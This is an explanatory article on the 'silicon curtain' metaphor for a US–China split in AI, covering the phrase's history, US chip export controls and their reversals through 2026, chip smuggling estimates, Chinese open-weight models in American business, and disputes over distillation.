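# The "silicon curtain": is AI dividing into American and Chinese spheres?

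## What the phrase claims and who uses it

"Silicon curtain" refers to a claimed division of the world's chips, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital platforms into two spheres, one American-led and one Chinese. It adapts "iron curtain", the Cold War phrase for the line between Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe and the West. Journalists and former officials began to apply curtain metaphors to US–China technology disputes in 2018 and 2019. The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought "silicon curtain" to a wide readership in 2024, and by 2026 Chinese diplomats were using it and close variants to criticize Washington.

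The original phrase, "iron curtain", comes from the theatre, where it meant a fireproof screen that could drop in front of the stage. Writers used it for any impenetrable barrier long before the Cold War, according to *iron curtain / bamboo curtain* (2024), an entry on an etymology website, though Winston Churchill may have been the first to apply it to Soviet domination of Eastern Europe after the Second World War. He used it in a speech at Fulton, Missouri, on 5 March 1946, when he was no longer British prime minister. Some people date the start of the Cold War from that speech, according to *What's the Context?* (2021), a post on the British government's history blog.

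In *Address given by Winston Churchill (Fulton, 5 March 1946)*, Churchill said that "an iron curtain has descended across the Continent" from Stettin on the Baltic to Trieste on the Adriatic. He placed eight capitals behind it, including Warsaw, Berlin, Prague and Budapest, and said that all of them lay in the Soviet sphere and were subject to Soviet influence and a high degree of control from Moscow. He was claiming that the line could be drawn on a map, that each city was on one side or the other, and that a single power ruled everything behind it. The division soon became less clear. Yugoslavia and Austria both had capitals on his list, but Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948 and Austria became neutral in 1955. The phrase "silicon curtain" still implies the same claims, and anyone who uses it has to say what the line now runs through.

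### Chips, controls, decoupling and open models

Computer chips are made of silicon. AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which AI models need. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and training adjusts them step by step until the model gives useful answers. "Compute" means the computing power available to train and run models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. A company can also use rented chips in another country over a network, which is called remote access, so a chip's users may not be from the country where it is located.

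Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so the controls need not amount to a ban. Washington first put such controls on advanced chips bound for China in 2022 and has widened them since, according to *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026), an AFP report carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News.

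Decoupling means reducing or ending trade, investment and research ties between two economies. If two countries stop trading one class of chip but still trade phones and soybeans and exchange students, an economist would call that partial decoupling. The word "curtain", by contrast, implies that the separation is either complete or absent.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Once thousands of people have copied the file, the developer cannot recall it, and customs officers cannot stop it as they could a shipment of chips. Running the model still requires chips, however, so a country may have free access to models and still be short of compute. A barrier in hardware therefore does not show whether AI as a whole is divided.

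### From "AI cold war" to "silicon curtain"

The current vocabulary took shape within about a year. In October 2018 the journalist Nicholas Thompson and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" in the magazine Wired. They described the United States and China as retreating into competitive isolation, and feared that AI would strengthen authoritarian rule in China. The next month Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary, warned an audience in Singapore of an "economic iron curtain", with new walls going up on both sides. At the end of the year Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *Year in Review* that a US–China "tech cold war" had started in 2018 and that the global technology system might splinter into distinct spheres of influence in 2019.

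The image became established in May 2019, when the Trump administration barred exports of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese company that was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. Within days an agency article, TechCentral's *Team America or Team China?* (2019), said that a "digital Iron Curtain" had come down and that leaders elsewhere would face difficult choices between the two sides. South China Morning Post's *Tech cold war* used the same phrase throughout. In June, Ota (2019), in *Fears of 'digital iron curtain' spread as US and China dig in*, reported in the Nikkei Asian Review that a tariff dispute was turning into a technology war, which some feared would divide the world permanently. By then the phrase was common, and it referred mainly to telephone networks.

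Two objections arose almost at once, and both still matter. The first is that China began the division. Its authorities had built the Great Firewall, their system of internet censorship, years before the Huawei ban, and had kept out Google and Facebook while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent grew at home. Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup* described the Trump administration as drawing further a "digital curtain" that Beijing had started to close. The second objection is that the comparison with the Iron Curtain is weak. BloombergQuint's *Digital Cold War* concluded that a digital curtain might turn out "so porous and meandering that it could hardly be called iron". China, unlike the Soviet Union, is deeply integrated into the world economy, and countries do not line up by ideology. Vietnam, for example, shares some of Beijing's views on internet freedom but regards China as its greatest security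 threat and would not use Huawei in its 5G mobile networks.

The phrase "silicon curtain" was in print well before Harari's book. Eric Boehm's article *A Silicon Curtain Descends* appeared in the American libertarian magazine Reason in February 2021, and he may not have been the first to use the phrase. The article's immediate subject was again Huawei. It began with a 2019 speech in which Vice President Mike Pence accused China of erasing the boundary between civilian and military technology but denied that America sought decoupling. Boehm thought the administration's conduct suggested otherwise. Under pressure from the US Commerce Department, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would stop filling Huawei's orders. The Dutch company ASML, one of the very few makers of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, cancelled a sale to China's largest chipmaker after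 the US government intervened. Washington had in effect made both foreign companies choose between America and China.

Boehm blamed Washington only in part. He borrowed the term "technonationalism" from Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment, who used it for the habit of viewing private technology as a matter of national security and saw that habit in both Washington and Beijing. Boehm acknowledged circumstantial evidence against Huawei, such as its founder's military past, but found "no smoking gun". He also thought a full decoupling might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve, since it would make the world poorer and armed conflict more likely.

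### Harari's argument

Harari made the phrase famous with *Nexus*, his history of information networks, published in September 2024 after the Guardian ran an extract that August. He used it to describe a division in information itself rather than in telecoms equipment. In his account, the silicon curtain is made of code, not barbed wire like the Iron Curtain, and it passes through every phone and server. The software on a person's phone determines which side they live on, whose algorithms shape what they see, and where their data goes.

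In the nineteenth century, industrial powers took raw materials such as cotton from their colonies and kept the factories and profits at home. Harari thinks data could play the same role in the AI age. The problem would be worse with data, because it crosses the world almost instantly and algorithms take up little room, so all the processing can happen in one place. A few governments or companies could gather data from everywhere, train their systems on it and sell the results back. Countries that supplied the data but owned none of the systems would be "data colonies", dependent on a distant hub without having been invaded.

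A single hub is only one possible outcome, though. Governments that fear such dependence shut out foreign apps and equipment, and the leading powers deny each other chips. Harari expects this to produce rival digital empires whose systems become less and less alike. Their software and hardware differ, as do their rules and purposes. In China, digital technology must above all strengthen the state, while in the United States private companies take the lead. He suggests that people in the two spheres could eventually hold different ideas about matters as basic as what a person's identity is. They would then find it harder to agree on anything, including limits on dangerous AI.

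The division of AI into two spheres and the creation of data colonies are separate dangers, and defending against one can worsen the other. A country that closes itself off to avoid becoming a data colony deepens the division, while one that keeps its networks open may end up supplying data to both empires. Harari also uses "silicon curtain" to mean a barrier between all humans and algorithms that none of them understand. Evidence about US–China trade has no bearing on that barrier, because it would not divide the two countries from each other.

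His case for the first is mostly historical analogy and projection. It does not measure how far the two systems had already diverged in 2024. The more distant steps, from different apps to different ideas of the self, are speculation. The nearer steps can be checked by looking at whether the two sides use different hardware and software, and whether third countries depend on one side.

### The Chinese usage

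The Chinese terms are 铁幕 (iron curtain), 科技铁幕 (technological iron curtain), 硅幕 (silicon curtain) and 科技冷战 (tech cold war). Chinese political writing usually uses them for something the United States is doing. State media used the image as early as February 2020, when CGTN's *Escalation of decoupling divides the world* (2020) rewrote Churchill's iron curtain sentence for the Huawei dispute. It replaced his two ports with products, from 5G through semiconductor equipment to aircraft engines, and declared that a "new iron curtain has descended across tech". Yu's *Has the US Technological Iron Curtain Become a Lead Balloon?* (2023), in the Hong Kong newspaper Ta Kung Pao, mocked the barrier after Huawei released a new phone despite American sanctions.

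Senior Chinese officials have since used the image too. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters in March 2025 that science and technology should not be used to put up an "iron curtain", according to CGTN's *Wang Yi on China-US tech war* (2025). Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, has used the image at least three times in 2026. At a business dinner on 17 June he said that nobody should erect another 铁幕 ("iron curtain") in AI, as reported in TMTPost's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026). In the People's Daily on 23 September he made much the same plea but used 硅幕 ("silicon curtain"), according to TMTPost's *中国驻美国大使谢锋：推动中美建设性战略稳定关系落地落实*. A week later, in an interview with Newsweek, he used "iron curtain" again and called AI a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation", as quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). Xie seems to use the two terms interchangeably.

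The fullest Chinese discussion of 硅幕 is *环球圆桌对话:美国试图拉下一道冷战式"硅幕"?难!* (2026), a roundtable on whether America can lower a Cold War-style silicon curtain, which its title calls hard. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published it in late February, a few weeks after Washington had begun to enlarge Pax Silica, its new supply-chain group. The participants were Li Zheng, Zhang Weiwei and Liu Weidong, all from research institutes in Beijing. Liu observed that writers had plainly modelled the word on "iron curtain", and he found the same zero-sum thinking behind both. But he said the Iron Curtain was an almost complete barrier between two blocs that had little to do with each other, whereas the United States and China are so entangled that Washington can only be selective and must keep weighing the harm to itself. He expected the attempt to fail. Zhang's worry was closer to Harari's data colonies: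 poorer countries could end up on the periphery of a system with the United States at its centre.

The most recent example is from 4 December 2026, when Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against a "technological iron curtain" (科技铁幕). AFP's English-language report put the warning next to testimony that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had just given in Congress. The ministry's transcript, which the Chinese military's news site reposted as 中国军网's *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026), shows that Guo used the phrase in answer to a different question. When a Reuters reporter asked about Huang, Guo replied only that China opposes drawing ideological lines and turning trade and technology into security issues. Chinese state television then asked about a resolution on the peaceful use of technology that China had put before the UN General Assembly. Guo said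 the vote showed that abusing export controls and building a technological iron curtain had no popular support. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026), *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, also links the phrase to the resolution.

Guo was speaking of a widening gap between North and South and of the claims of developing countries, so his curtain separates rich from poor at least as much as America from China. When he discussed the American chip rule of November 2026, he instead used the terms "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's law outside its borders (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry*, 2026). In these statements Wang, Xie and Guo all spoke of a curtain rather than a 科技冷战 ("tech cold war"), but a handful of remarks cannot prove that officials avoid the latter term.

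Beijing's dislike of "new cold war" is better documented. In August 2020 Fortune reported the official line under the headline *China says it has no interest in a 'new Cold War'* (2020), and Wang Yi told Xinhua that China was not the former Soviet Union and that the United States was artificially creating a new Cold War (Cho, *"Today's China is not the former Soviet Union"*). Chinese writers nevertheless accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality" (冷战思维) all the time, as Liu did in the roundtable. "New cold war" describes a relationship between two blocs and casts China as the Soviet Union, the side that lost. A "cold war mentality" is an attitude that one party can have alone, so a government can accuse its rival of it while denying that the two are in a cold war.

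This framing is also convenient for Beijing, because it lets other countries disapprove of one power with outdated ideas, rather than feel, as they may, that they have to choose between two blocs. It also leaves out China's own barriers. The Great Firewall is older than the controls Washington first put on advanced chips for China in 2022, and Beijing has proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools, according to an AFP report carried by Dunya News.

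### Description, warning and accusation

People use "silicon curtain" in three ways. Some use it to say that the division already exists, as the agency article of May 2019 did. Others, including Paulson, Boehm and, for the most part, Harari, use it to warn that a division will come if governments carry on as they are. Chinese officials use it to accuse a particular party of creating the division.

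The distinction matters because the same facts can count against one of these claims and not another. If large numbers of chips are getting past the controls, that is evidence against the description, at least for chips. The warning could still come true, since governments may tighten enforcement, and if it never does, that may be because governments heeded it. The accusation is hardly affected, because it concerns what Washington is trying to do. Liu could therefore accuse the United States of lowering a curtain and predict in the same article that it would fail, without contradicting himself.

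Only the description says how things stand now, and to test it one has to break it into smaller questions:

- Which parts of AI are separated? Chips, models, research, platforms and investment could each have a barrier of a different height, or none.
- How much still crosses? A legal prohibition shows what a government wants. Sales, smuggling, rented compute, downloads and joint papers show what happens.
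- Do other countries line up on two sides? Churchill could assign each capital to a sphere. If many governments buy from both powers, or join an American group while running Chinese models, the map has no clean line.
- Does the barrier last? The Iron Curtain stood for more than forty years, while a licensing rule can change with an election, a trade deal or a new Chinese chip.

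## How far chips and computing power are separated

US law restricts China's access to the most powerful AI chips, and Beijing has steered Chinese companies towards domestic ones. Neither barrier is complete. Washington can license sales, and it has revised which ones it allows several times. Chinese companies have also bought restricted chips from smugglers and rented them in other countries.

### How the US controls work

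The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. It decides whether to restrict a chip mainly by its speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. Some slower chips also need a licence because they pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

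A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to China must apply for a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a "presumption of denial," BIS refuses almost every application, while under "case-by-case review" it considers each on its merits. Washington can therefore allow or block sales by changing the review policy, without changing the performance threshold that determines which chips are restricted.

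The Entity List restricts sales to named companies. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company any goods that fall under US export rules, even those its competitors can buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers.

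US rules also reach factories in other countries through the foreign direct product rule, which covers products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so Washington could make TSMC stop supplying Huawei in 2020. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added more rules of this type. In January 2025, the bureau required foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can establish otherwise. A Chinese company therefore cannot get round the controls simply by designing its own AI chip and ordering it from Taiwan.

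### The rules and their reversals, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced chips bound for China and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China legally.

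On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the connection test. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explained. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, as its parent did. That requirement has remained in force through every later policy change, and BIS reaffirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

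In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights of some AI models. Of all the American measures, it came closest to dividing the world into spheres. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule never took practical effect, though it was not formally repealed until November 2026.

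Policy on individual chips changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with processing power below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 anyway, which halted sales, but in July it said it would grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours controls, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

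The legal basis followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list remote users from China and seven other places, and buyers must screen out unauthorised ones.

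### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent it abroad, in Malaysia for example. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.

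The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes three main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
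- Foundries and chip packagers have fewer ways to show that a chip from a Chinese designer is not a restricted one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 H100s. A small Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips, but training a leading model can take a hundred thousand or more. The rule adds together data centres that share resources, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt.

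*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that the rule applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from China. For now, a Chinese lab may find it easier to rent Nvidia chips in Texas than in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that closing only the route through foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent in America instead. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close both routes by defining remote access as a form of export.

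### China's side of the barrier

Beijing has also tried to keep American chips out. In July 2025, soon after Washington reopened H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, so an American licence does not guarantee a sale. Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to forgo US chips to drive self-reliance.

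The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek concluded that the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The newer Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, still lags the H100, according to an analysis by David Feith, a supporter of controls, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Even so, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Baidu and Ant Group have trained large models on domestic hardware. Models trained this way require different software from Nvidia's, and programmers who learn it have less reason to return to Nvidia. This is probably the closest thing in hardware to the rival systems that Harari predicted.

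China's strongest means of retaliation is its dominance in processing several minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. It has restricted exports of gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony and rare earths by requiring licences. In October 2025 it also announced controls on some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips.

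Both governments then eased some of their controls because the damage had grown too great, though each still has controls that hurt the other. China agreed to issue general licences for the five groups of minerals to US users and their suppliers, which in effect removed some controls dating from 2023, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. In return, Washington suspended for a year, from 10 November 2025, a six-week-old rule that had extended the Entity List to affiliates of the listed companies.

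### How much gets through

Estimates of China's total compute give some idea of the leakage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The central figure is about 14 percent of the 20 million that the research group Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. Most of the supply came from domestic chips and rented foreign ones, while legal purchases and smuggling contributed smaller but meaningful amounts.

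Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* tallied roughly 157,000 chips across individual cases, using evidence that included journalists' interviews, sales contracts and photographs. The total may count some chips twice, once when they left the legal supply chain and again when somebody resold them in China, and it leaves out undiscovered cases.

Nanos and colleagues give a much higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At one and a half to two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Most of that gap could have an innocent explanation, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan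 by where it first shipped them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The statistics are good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, but weaker evidence of how much of it was illegal, because customs data do not show which chips the servers contained, and Washington might have licensed some of them.

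### A worked example: Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium's note estimates how policy could affect these flows. It compares two scenarios, using the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the first, Washington takes a "transactional" approach and lets Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

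| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium also writes that enforcement "doubles" the gap "from 6x to 12x in 2027". If these are the 2027 gaps without and with enforcement, and US compute is 120 units in both cases, Chinese firms would have 20 units without enforcement and 10 with it. The channels that enforcement closes would then have supplied half of China's compute.

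That result assumes that US compute stays the same and that Chinese factories make up none of the loss by 2027. If the chips denied to China went to American data centres, the US total would rise, and the ratio would be the same if the closed channels had supplied only about 46 percent.

The wording could also mean that the ratio is 6 before enforcement begins and reaches 12 in 2027. The transactional scenario peaks at 7 in 2027, so 6 may well be a starting point. If it is, the calculation fails, because US growth alone could double the ratio. For example, if US compute rose from 60 units to 120 while China's stayed at 10, the ratio would go from 6 to 12 without China losing any chips. The "about half" estimate of the leakage therefore holds only if 6 is not a starting point.

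The size of the compute gap also doesn't show whether the border is open or closed. The table has a ratio of 5 for 2030 both when Chinese firms rent American compute freely and their own factories do poorly, and when the border is nearly shut and the factories do well.

China's computing power can grow even as the gap widens. If US compute grew fivefold between 2027 and 2030, from 120 units to 600, and the US then had 17 times as much as China, China would have about 35 units, up from 10. Whether there is a curtain depends on what crosses between the two countries, and a great deal crossed before November 2026.

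### Effects on Chinese labs

Chinese labs were short of compute before the new rule. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said so publicly, according to Feith. Yet in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead in models at only six to nine months, despite about seven times as much compute.

The rule may lengthen that lead. Chinese labs such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot had been catching up with their American rivals, but fallout from the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed could slow them, according to *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates a lag of up to nine months, which does not exceed Wang's range. Ahmed attributes the threat partly to a crackdown on distillation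 (the training of one model on another's outputs).

Nvidia reacted at once, reportedly telling its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But existing operators still have until February to seek licences, and BIS could grant them. So far, the delays at Chinese labs have only been forecast.

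### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls point to how few chips China can make. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and says Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027. It estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted. These ratios are higher than Rhodium's partly because they count only one year's new chips and leave out older and rented ones. The institute also argues that China will build up its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips would add to its supply without making it more dependent.

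Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, think they speed up the self-reliance that Washington fears and give up the chance to keep China dependent on American chips. Their best evidence is the growth of Chinese manufacturing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of that capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) a year. Baidu and Ant's move to domestic hardware also supports this view. Experts in AFP's report for the Deccan Chronicle said that the latest restrictions hurt China in the short term but add to Beijing's incentive to become self-reliant.

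These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the Institute for Progress estimates what Huawei will produce in 2026, while SemiAnalysis describes what the factories could produce if they made nothing else. A die also needs high-bandwidth memory to become a finished AI chip, and the United States restricts that memory too. The supporters have the stronger case on current output, and a forecast of large capacity does not yet refute it.

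Whether the controls caused the Chinese effort is harder to settle. Beijing was subsidising chips long before 2022, which supports the Institute for Progress's view. But losing access to a better chip forces Baidu to use a worse one, which a subsidy does not do. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) had already listed the belief that controls would throttle Chinese chip production among the questionable assumptions of US policy.

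In its 2026 scenarios, the effect of enforcement on the American lead in 2030 depends on whether enforcement itself speeds up the growth of Chinese output. If Chinese output grows at the same rate under either policy, enforcement leaves a larger lead, with a ratio of 17 rather than 5 if growth is weak, or 5 rather than 3 if it is strong. If enforcement turns weak growth into strong growth, the 2030 ratio is 5 under either policy, though the 2027 ratio would still be 12 with enforcement and 7 under the transactional policy.

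How much that temporary lead matters depends on the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many China hawks in Washington think this work could be fully automated within months, which could give whoever is ahead a decisive advantage. If they are right, a lead in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens by 2030. Huang expects a more gradual process, in which long-term dependence on American chips would matter more. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably not commit fully to either course.

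## What still crosses in models, research, platforms and investment

A government can stop chips at customs or refuse to license them. Models, research, online platforms and investment cross the border in other ways. Some barriers to them are American or Chinese laws, and others are the terms of service of private companies.

### American models in China

OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025, and so are Anthropic's. That month Anthropic also barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gave two main reasons: authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data, and customers could use Claude to develop competing models. These restrictions are company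 policies. In 2026 the US government also used export controls to temporarily curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the Global Times report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

China has its own barrier. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Apple therefore turned to Alibaba for the AI features of iPhones sold in China. The rules do not cover companies that use a model only internally.

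Individuals in China still reach ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to get round Anthropic's restrictions, and Anthropic responded by increasing detection (Chang, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. By 12 November it had not said how many checks it had made or accounts it had closed, and users with Chinese passports described different outcomes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, 2026). The extent of this use is therefore unknown.

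### Chinese models in American companies

Much more is known about traffic in the other direction, because the leading Chinese labs publish their weights. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 open models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives (models made by adapting a published one) were based on a Chinese model.

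Downloads are a poor measure of use, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that saves one copy and serves millions of customers from it counts once. The totals also classify models by the developer's headquarters and omit users' locations, so they cannot by themselves show how much crosses the border.

OpenRouter is an online marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models and counts the tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5 percent of American companies' tokens there. From February 2026 the share was above 30 percent every week and reached 46 percent, according to 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. By late July it was about 60 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese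 AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The main attraction is price. OpenRouter's analysts say Chinese open models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however, since a company that wants only one supplier has little need of a marketplace. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that 6.1 percent of those that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026). In August, open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in large companies, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026).

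Chinese models dominate American companies' spending on open models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive most enterprise AI spending overall. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026. Chinese models took 89 percent of the companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone took 61 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The three American companies received 69 percent of all enterprise AI spending, or $122.7 billion out of $177 billion. Open models handled about 2,900 trillion tokens a month at an average price of 13 cents per million, which comes to about $4.5 billion a year. If the token and spending figures cover the same companies, open models account for less than 3 percent of enterprise AI spending.

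Not all of that revenue goes to China. An American company can run Kimi on servers in the United States and pay only the American firm that operates them. Moonshot then receives none of the customer's data and may receive no money. This is quite unlike the data colony Harari described, although the customer still depends on a Chinese lab for the next version.

### Why published weights are hard to stop

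A government that wanted to keep out an open-weight model could order websites to remove it, forbid cloud companies to host it, or punish businesses for using it. Large companies would probably comply. But none of these steps would delete the copies that people have already downloaded, such as those researchers archive to repeat an experiment.

Adapted models are harder still to identify. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Associated Press). A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covered such products, and inspectors would need a way to recognise them.

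In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House might impose sanctions on several Chinese models, which would limit their use in the United States, The National reported. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off access, according to Chen and Li. Beijing could end the supply of new models more simply, by telling its labs to stop publishing them.

### The dispute over distillation

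Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, transfers a model's abilities across the border without transferring its weights. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

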